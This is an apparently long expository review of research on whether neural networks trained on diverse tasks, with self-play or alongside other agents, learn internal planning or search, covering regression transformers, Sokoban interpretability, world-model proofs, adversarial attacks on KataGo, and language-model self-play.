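Training on many tasks can change a network in several ways that are easy to confuse. The network may do better on tasks it was not trained on. It may learn in context, adjusting to a new task from the examples or experience in its current input while its weights stay fixed. Or it may search internally among possible answers or plans. Only internal search is learned optimization in the strict sense. In the toy model from Hubinger and colleagues, search outperforms tuned responses once there are enough different tasks. But most experiments on task diversity measure generalization or in-context learning, and a network could do both without searching.

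### From remembered tasks to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network receives a sequence of 16 inputs x, each also a list of eight numbers, with outputs

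y = w · x + noise.

The network needs to infer w to predict each output from its input and the examples before it. The researchers drew M values of w at random, trained the network on only those, and then tested it on new ones.

Regression suits this question because the best possible predictions are known for two cases. If the M training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them,

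ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the examples came from task i. If w can be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling w slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X and y contain the inputs and outputs seen so far, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and the training tasks were lines with slopes of 1 and 3. After many examples from a line with a slope of 5, the first method would estimate a slope of 3, the closest slope in its training tasks. Ridge regression would estimate about 5.

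With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's predictions matched those of the method that remembers tasks, and it did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. To find where the change happened, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more data on the same tasks. The extra data moved the predictions towards the method that remembers tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above the threshold, so the network improved at tasks it had never seen.

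This is surprising because relying on the remembered tasks would still have given a better score in training. Training therefore seems to favour methods that are easy to learn, not only those that score best. When the researchers trained a smaller network four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The toy model predicts the same for a switch to search, but the general method here may or may not involve search.

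The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can memorize more tasks. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers, the threshold only roughly doubled, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

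*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) reports a similar change in image classification, using tasks based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained networks with different random seeds and numbers of tasks, and almost every network either memorized its tasks or learned a general method. At around 6,000 tasks, only some training runs found the general method. Task diversity can therefore favour a general method without guaranteeing that training will reach it, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call reachability.

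### Does learning from examples involve search?

Matching the predictions of ridge regression does not show that a network searches. Ridge regression gives the weights w that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights, so a network that matches it gives the same answers as an optimizer. But a formula can find these weights directly, without comparing alternatives.

One proposal is that transformers carry out gradient descent in their activations, the temporary values they compute while processing an input. Suppose the first guess is w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yⱼxⱼ. The prediction for a new input x is then

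ŷ = η Σ yⱼ(xⱼ · x).

This is a sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of their input. A simplified form of attention can compute this kind of sum, and more layers could take further steps.

In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers that do regression this way are mesa-optimizers, because they reduce an error of their own while processing the input. Raventós and colleagues are more cautious about the general idea. They note that earlier papers found weights that would make a transformer perform gradient descent, but that more experiments are needed to establish whether trained transformers use anything similar. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) objects that such regression is not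 agentic behaviour.

The second objection seems irrelevant, since the definition from Hubinger and colleagues does not require an agent. A transformer that repeatedly improved an estimate using an explicit internal measure of error would meet the definition. One that took only a single step might not, because the calculation above is just a weighted sum. Even repeated improvement would not be planning, because the network would be fitting the examples it was given without evaluating the consequences of any action.

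### Adapting to unfamiliar worlds

Training on diverse tasks has more opportunity to produce planning when the network is an agent that acts in an environment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a goal, a layout and a set of rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when they come close together. Some rules are hidden from the agent, so it has to experiment.

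During training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task. The world reset between attempts, but the agent kept its memory. On new tasks, it tried objects, found a solution and then improved it within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. This is clear evidence of in-context learning.

The team reports that the size and complexity of the set of training tasks affected how well the agent adapted. Even with diverse training tasks, an agent with an ordinary recurrent network, which carries a limited memory from one moment to the next, could not adapt in these worlds. The team also used an automatic curriculum that selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, because most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard to learn from.

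AdA is weaker evidence about internal search. Its designers gave it a component that predicts rewards and actions up to four steps ahead, so any look-ahead inside the agent might not have come from the diversity of its training tasks. Some tasks also include other players, so the results do not separate the effects of ecological demands from those of social ones.

### Signs of planning in Sokoban

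The best evidence of learned planning comes from a much simpler setting, the puzzle Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The networks learned from rewards, without being given a model of the game's rules or a planning procedure. The most successful design, called a DRC, stores its memory in a grid that matches the board. The main version runs three layers of computation three times before each move.

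After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of new levels. A standard image-processing network solved 96%. A network with a built-in way to simulate the future solved 84%, and two others with built-in planning structures solved 56% and 57%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to handle unfamiliar levels, learn from limited data and do better with more time before acting. To test the effect of extra time, they made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve. These results suggest planning, but they don't show what the network does with the extra time. It might just need several steps to combine information from opposite sides of the board.

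### How researchers test for a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC to find out whether it represents future moves, whether it improves them before acting, and whether those representations control its behaviour.

They began with probes. For each square on the board, a probe had to predict the direction in which the next box would leave it, or that no box ever would. Another probe made a similar prediction about the agent's own route. The researchers let the network play 3,000 levels, so they knew the correct answers, and trained the probes to read them from the network's activations. At each square, one layer of the network holds a list of 32 numbers, g. The probe gives each answer k a score,

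sₖ = wₖ · g,

and chooses the answer with the highest score. (It may also add a constant to each score.)

Such a simple probe can do little to work out a route by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's activations, and these did much worse. The network had therefore already computed information about its later moves.

A probe alone cannot show that the network has a plan, because activations can carry information about the future as a side effect. For example, if a network always pushes a box towards the nearest target, a probe might predict the box's route from the network's record of the target's position, even if the network only ever computes the next move.

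Bush and colleagues next examined how the predicted moves changed while the network computed. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and decoded its intended moves after each round. The predictions became steadily more accurate. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that led to a dead end with a longer one that worked. The researchers chose these levels as examples, so they are more useful as illustrations of the process than as proof of it.

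The third step, intervention, tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers added the probe's own weights for a chosen answer to the network's activations:

g′ = g + wₖ.

This raises the score for answer k by |wₖ|², which should make the network represent that answer more strongly. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They then inserted "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

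The table gives the percentage of levels the network solved by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also inserted values from probes with random weights, because any disturbance might change the network's behavior.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
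| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions worked far more often with the trained probes than with random ones, especially in the third layer. Results varied widely between random probes, so the difference for boxes in the first layer is less certain. But overall the network seems to act on these representations. They also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from extra thinking time.

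Two routes in a specially designed level make an easy test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, intervened on standard difficult levels instead. Their results show why prediction and control need separate tests:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score) | Average success when researchers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% |
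| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |

The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. The probe for the agent's direction predicted its route fairly well, but changing what the probe read rarely changed the route. The plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go. The average for boxes also understates the effect, because the network tended not to follow changes that would trap a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

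In the same study, waiting helped because it gave the agent time to improve its plan. The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training had apparently taught the network to delay until it had a better plan.

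### Does the Sokoban network search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan, which they defined as a sequence of future actions, from search, which they defined as producing several full or partial plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found strong evidence that the network they studied had a plan, but concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the amount of computation that helped the network had no relation to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

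The 2025 study examined the weights and found a mechanism much closer to search. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory (each a grid of values covering the board), 59 represent parts of a route. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means that the box or agent will move right from that square. The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks possible moves beside the boxes, the agent and the targets.
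2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can replace it.
4. If two routes require different moves from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 route channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections that let the routes suppress each other. They also found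 the mechanisms for extending routes and choosing between them in four other networks that they trained separately.

They conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer. The evidence for planning is convincing, since the network represents alternative routes, discards those that fail and acts on the one that remains. It is less clear whether the network has the explicit internal objective that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the values in the route channels do not reflect a route's length. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

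Taufeeque and colleagues regard the route values as a learned objective that differs harmlessly from the training reward. But the preference for short routes may instead be part of how the mechanism works, without the network ever representing it as a goal. On a strict reading of the definition, the network is a planner, but it is still unclear whether it is a mesa-optimizer. Any broader account of its goals would also have to explain the 21 channels the researchers could not interpret.

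### Why general agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically, without looking inside a network, that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their paper, *General agents contain world models*, uses "world model" to mean a model that gives the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state.

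The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not act at random. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

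Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.24 when the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, 0.07 with 101, and 0.02 with 1,001. Agents that succeed at longer sequences of subgoals must therefore know more about their environment.

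The proof by Richens and colleagues works by giving the agent choices between goals. If a lever opens a door 70% of the time, the agent can be asked before 100 pulls to choose one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent should choose "more" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches, near 70, gives an estimate of how often the lever opens the door. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, so an agent could acquire a general model from a fairly limited range of tasks.

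The length of the goals matters, since the researchers also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next state without its behaviour revealing anything about P. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered more accurate models as agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment and to randomness.

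But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose someone computed the best action for every goal and situation and stored the answers in a table. An agent that looked up its actions in the table would satisfy the theorem's conditions, so we could recover the environment's rules from its choices. But the agent would never compare plans, because whoever made the table had already done so. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with their example of a bottle cap.

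The theorem gives search an indirect advantage, since a table of this kind quickly becomes too large to learn or store. A network with an accurate model also already has one of the main components of a planner. These are reasons to expect planning in practice, but the theorem does not prove either of them.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their proof could "explain away" evolutionary theories in which uncertain resources or social complexity gave rise to abilities such as planning and social reasoning, because the proof uses simple navigation goals and a single agent. This goes too far, because the theorem describes what an agent must know if it is good at many long tasks, whereas the biological dispute is about which pressures made some animals good at them. The result does show that other agents are not logically necessary for learning a world model, much as the octopus shows that group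 living is not necessary for a large brain.

### Language models trained in many environments

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models in many simulated environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) does this for tool use, in which a model completes a task by operating software. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights in 50, 75 or 85 environments. All three models improved at unfamiliar multi-step tasks as the number of environments rose. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which the researchers attribute to overlap between environments. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second added only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain even if each new environment were equally useful.

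*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 25,000 real problems from programming contests with training it on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, each training a different skill, such as deduction. The model trained on the four environments did better on mathematics, which neither set was designed to teach, and solved more programming problems when it had ten attempts at each. However, the two sets contain different kinds of problem, so the number of environments may not explain the difference.

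*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" for several different changes. They may collect more experience of the same tasks, add tasks under the same rules, or create worlds with new rules. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, compares easy and hard tasks within the same environment, so the rules stay fixed. The difference matters for planning because the toy model's case for search is strongest when the rules stay the same. Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

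The results on tool use and programming measure performance, so they support the claim that diversity improves generalization, but they do not show what changed inside the models. A model trained in 85 environments might plan better, or it might have learned habits that are useful almost everywhere, such as reading an error message before trying again. Determining which would require probes and interventions like those used for Sokoban. These would be harder to apply to a language model because it can also work through a plan in the text it writes.

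### Many puzzles or demanding puzzles?

Diversity may not be why the Sokoban networks learned to plan, even though they trained on about 900,000 levels. Each level rewards planning by itself, because a bad push can be impossible to undo. It is also unclear whether each level should count as a separate task, since the layouts differ but the rules, the four boxes and the goal are always the same.

Guez and colleagues came closest to separating these explanations when they trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the main DRC still generalized well. It solved only 6.5 percentage points fewer of the new levels than of its training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller DRC. Cutting the number of levels ninetyfold therefore did much less harm than we might expect if the number of levels mattered most.

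Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse than those trained on more, even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues think a larger set helps because it provides a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the network for harder ones. If so, networks could need diverse levels to learn to plan, even if diversity is not what makes planning useful.

In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. As training continued, the benefit persisted on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned better rules of thumb for them. Both results come from the same network trained on the same levels, so the number of training puzzles cannot explain the difference, but the difficulty of the individual puzzles probably does.

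The network's design may also matter. A DRC has a memory shaped like the board and repeats its computation before every move. Both features suit the route-building mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a more conventional network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

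To test this directly, researchers could train identical networks on different numbers of levels, using one version of the game where the player can only push boxes and another where the player can also pull them. They could then look for plans in every network and intervene on any they found. If networks trained on a few thousand push-only levels planned, while networks trained on 900,000 push-and-pull levels did not, the structure of the puzzles would be the better explanation. The opposite result would favour diversity. Guez and colleagues have already trained networks on different numbers of levels, but they judged them only by how they played.

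## Does competition between learning agents keep raising the demands on them?

A Sokoban level stays the same however good the player becomes, so a network that has mastered the game has nothing more to learn from it. An opponent that is also learning could remove this limit. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* illustrates the difference with a solitary game on a Go board. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible, and has nothing more to learn after finding the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board. But if a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

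In an autocurriculum, agents keep setting one another new problems, much as predators and prey do in a biological arms race. This also makes them explore, because an agent with a successful strategy has little reason to try anything else until a rival learns to beat it. Just trying to win then leads it into situations it has never met. But it doesn't follow that each new problem will be harder than the last.

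### From wrestling to hide-and-seek

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained pairs of simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" to compete at racing to opposite goals, blocking a runner, sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. At first the agents earned rewards for basic skills such as standing up, but the researchers phased these out early in training and then rewarded only the result. The agents still learned skills that nobody had rewarded directly. Blockers raised a hand to stop the runner, runners learned to duck, and kickers moved quickly from side to side to fool the defender.

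Some of these skills were useful without an opponent. When the researchers pushed a sumo wrestler with simulated wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps at the weakest force and 123 at the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. This shows that the balance wrestlers learned from being pushed often carried over to a new setting, but balance doesn't require planning.

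Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used a richer game. One to three hiders tried to stay out of sight of one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers could not move. Rewards depended only on whether the seekers could see a hider, but six stages of strategy appeared:

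1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" on it to the shelter, which the simulated physics allowed.
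6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Their default network took 132 million games, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach it. They acknowledge that the game has a limited range of strategies and will probably not produce a seventh stage.

A hider that locks a ramp before the seekers can move might be planning, or it might be acting out of a habit learned by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can connect an early action to a later reward, so after 100 million games a hider might lock ramps without representing what a seeker would do with them.

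Baker and colleagues used five new tasks to test what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, comparing them with untrained networks and with networks rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, such as remembering where they had started. They did slightly worse than the networks rewarded for exploring at keeping count of hidden boxes. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the untrained networks and ended with the same score.

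The shelter result is surprising because hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. An agent that planned by predicting the effects of moving boxes should have had an advantage. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to transfer easily. The test was fairly harsh, though, because the researchers reset the network's final layer before each task.

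The autocurriculum in hide-and-seek depended on a varied environment as well as on competition. When the researchers varied the rooms and objects less from game to game, fewer stages appeared and some strategies were simpler. The experiment is therefore not evidence for the social explanation alone.

### How escalation stops

Unlike the model of brain evolution in which arms races collapse, self-play has no energy supply to exhaust. Escalation can still stop, and some of the reasons follow from the mathematics of the game.

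Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, start with games in which each agent's ability is a single number, as chess ratings assume. The expected result for agent v against agent w is then

φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)),

where f is skill and σ is a function that rises with the difference in skill. The direction in which v should change to improve its result is

∇φ = σ′(f(v) − f(w)) ∇f(v).

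The opponent affects only the multiplier σ′, so a change that helps against one opponent helps against all of them. If σ is S-shaped, however, the multiplier is close to zero when the opponent is much stronger, and the weaker agent gets almost no information about how to improve. This may explain why, when Bansal and colleagues always paired agents with the latest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered.

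Other games have no single scale of skill. In rock-paper-scissors, training against a player who favours rock makes an agent favour paper, which makes it worse against scissors. If two agents keep adapting to each other's latest strategy, they may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each change helps against the current opponent, but after a full cycle neither agent is better overall. Forgetting can cause similar cycles in more complicated games, because an old strategy works again once opponents forget how to beat it. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* suggests that humans largely avoid this problem because culture preserves what earlier generations learned.

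Agents can also settle on a few conventions, especially when they cooperate. *PopGen* (2026) reports five runs of a game in which partners must meet at one of four landmarks. Each run trained four agents separately through self-play. The four agents covered all the landmarks between them in only one run, and in another they all chose the same one. This is weak evidence that agents favour one convention, because four agents choosing at random would cover every landmark only about 9% of the time. The results from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, are more convincing. Most self-play pairs put onions in the pot but rarely fetched a dish or scooped the soup. An agent that trains with these pairs gets little practice with partners who do the other jobs.

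### Training against varied opponents

The usual remedy is to make agents face many different opponents. Bansal and colleagues tried choosing opponents at random from earlier stages of training. Humanoid wrestlers that had trained against versions from the more recent half of training won 63% of their matches against agents trained in other ways, while those that had faced only the latest version won 25%. Ant-shaped agents did best when their opponents were drawn from the whole of training. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a useful opponent in a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over.

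Even when training included older opponents, agents that trained for a long time became too specialized in beating one rival. Training three humanoids together produced better wrestlers than training one by self-play, but made little difference for ants. In a later experiment with wrestling ants, *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) found that choosing opponents from a population of four or eight agents worked better than choosing past versions at random.

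A large population of agents is not necessarily varied. Garnelo and colleagues point out that if every agent trains against every other, all have the same objective. They propose giving each agent its own set of opponents, for example, only the agents that currently beat it. AlphaStar's developers similarly trained "exploiters" alongside the main agents.

These methods make multi-agent training more like training on many tasks, a comparison Bansal and colleagues also make. So if training with a varied population produced an agent that plans, the variety of its opponents might explain this better than their learning does.

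### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can leave a serious weakness even in Go, which is competitive and far too complicated to memorize. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

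KataGo, which combines its network with a search procedure written by programmers, remained vulnerable even with deeper search. With KataGo examining 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. A human expert learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

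KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The updated program defeated the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a version from May 2024, which had trained on these positions for much longer. A new adversary beat it in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

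Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

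Both sides kept improving during this arms race, since each could usually beat its opponent's earlier versions. But every adversary used some form of the ring attack, and the differences between these forms hardly matter to a human defender. After nine rounds of improvement, KataGo still had not learned the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which was vulnerable too. They think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents similar to itself may never explore certain positions. They did not test this directly. KataGo can still plan, because its search explicitly compares future moves. But the search relies on the network's evaluation of each position, which can be badly wrong in positions that self-play rarely reaches. Strength against similar opponents is therefore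 poor evidence of general reasoning, even in a system that plans.

### Self-play between language models

Researchers have used self-play since the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the 1990s, mostly to make programs better at a particular game. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked in *SPIRAL* whether self-play could improve a language model's reasoning outside the game. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and its reward depended only on the game's result.

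The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Average before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
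| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains are large for the three base models but small for the last two, whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions or reason. Playing only Kuhn poker raised the first model's score to 43.4%, almost as high as playing all three games did. Such a small game seems unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics. Self-play may instead have made the base models use reasoning they had already learned from text.

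Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Training collapsed against random opponents, and fixed language models produced smaller gains than self-play. The researchers conclude that an adapting opponent is essential. But one of the fixed opponents, a Gemini model, won every game early in training, so the learner had few successes to learn from. A fixed opponent of suitable strength would be a better control. The researchers also present self-play's steady win rate of 51 to 52% against slightly older versions of the model as a sign of continuing challenge, but a model that had stopped improving or was cycling through the same strategies could produce similar figures.

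*Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only wins and losses teaches tricks specific to each game, because the reward does not favour reasoning that works in other settings. Its method therefore gives extra weight to reasoning that seems likely to transfer, and the paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, instead expanded the supply of games. They used language models to write 26 new two-player games, giving 29 families with the original three, and checked each game automatically. A small Qwen model first imitated a larger model's games and then trained by self-play. Its average on 13 benchmarks changed as follows:

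| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation of games from the three original families | 60.6% |
| Imitation of the same teacher on reasoning problems without games | 60.8% |
| Imitation of games from all 29 families | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and most of that gain did not require games. Self-play added 2.4 points. Using 29 game families rather than three added 1.9 points, so varied games helped even when the student was only copying. Imitation contributed much more than in *SPIRAL*, and competition much less. The two studies used different benchmarks and training data, so it is hard to say why.

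Competition between language models can also stall when they write the problems themselves. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions that another copy tries to answer. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero's progress levels off after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes such failures partly to checking only for differences in wording within the current batch, which lets questions return to earlier topics or keep testing the same skill in different words. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that progress stalls early, and suggests that this is because ordinary questions lack the reliable checks that games provide.

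### Pressure to win and pressure to plan

Competition rewards any change that wins more games, including better moves made without reasoning. The training method used by Liu and colleagues normally subtracts the average result for each game and side, so that a model doesn't get credit for an advantage such as moving first. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it simply gave its move, even though the games and the type of opponent were the same.

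With the correction, the models wrote something that looks like planning. In poker they worked out what would happen if they folded or called, then compared the results. Another language model judged that this kind of case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of answers to mathematics problems. This is the best sign in these experiments that competition can encourage planning. But the models had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning, so competition may have encouraged an existing ability rather than created one.

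Reactive rules may have been enough in hide-and-seek, which had only six main stages of strategy and gave the agents hundreds of millions of games to tune their responses. Go has far too many positions for reactive rules to be enough, but KataGo's programmers had already built in the search. Competition between learning agents can keep demanding harder skills, at least for a while, but none of these experiments shows that it made a network develop planning from scratch.

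## Do networks trained with other agents model them and plan around them?

Most of the experiments on competition judged agents by how they played. But behaviour alone often cannot distinguish planning from habit, so researchers also look inside the network for an opponent model, an internal representation of another agent's policy, goal or next action. (The other agent can be a partner as well as a rival.)

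An agent can have a lot of information about its opponent without using it to weigh its own options, so finding an opponent model would not be enough to show planning. The table separates four claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example in rock-paper-scissors | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reacts to others | It plays paper after the opponent plays rock | Its behaviour changes with the opponent's |
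| It encodes who they are | Its memory records that this opponent favours rock | A probe reads the trait more accurately from the network's activations than from its raw input |
| It predicts their actions | It computes a 50% chance that rock comes next | A probe reads the coming move, and changing what the probe reads changes the agent's behaviour |
| It uses the predictions to compare its own options | It works out the value of each possible move and picks the best | The network represents several options, and changing the prediction changes which one it picks |

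Only the last claim describes planning. Suppose an agent predicts that its opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. The value of its own move a is

V(a) = Σ p(b) u(a, b),

where p(b) is the probability of the opponent's move b, and u is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Paper is worth 0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. An agent that calculates these three numbers and compares them is planning, if only one move ahead. An agent that has learned to answer a run of rocks with paper makes the same choice without calculating any of them.

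### Opponent models that designers build in

Designers have been adding opponent models to neural networks for about a decade. In 2016, He He, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues gave a game-playing agent an additional network to represent the opponent's policy, using hand-picked features of the opponent. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToM-net, named after "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others want and believe. It learns separate summaries of each observed agent's lasting character and current state of mind.

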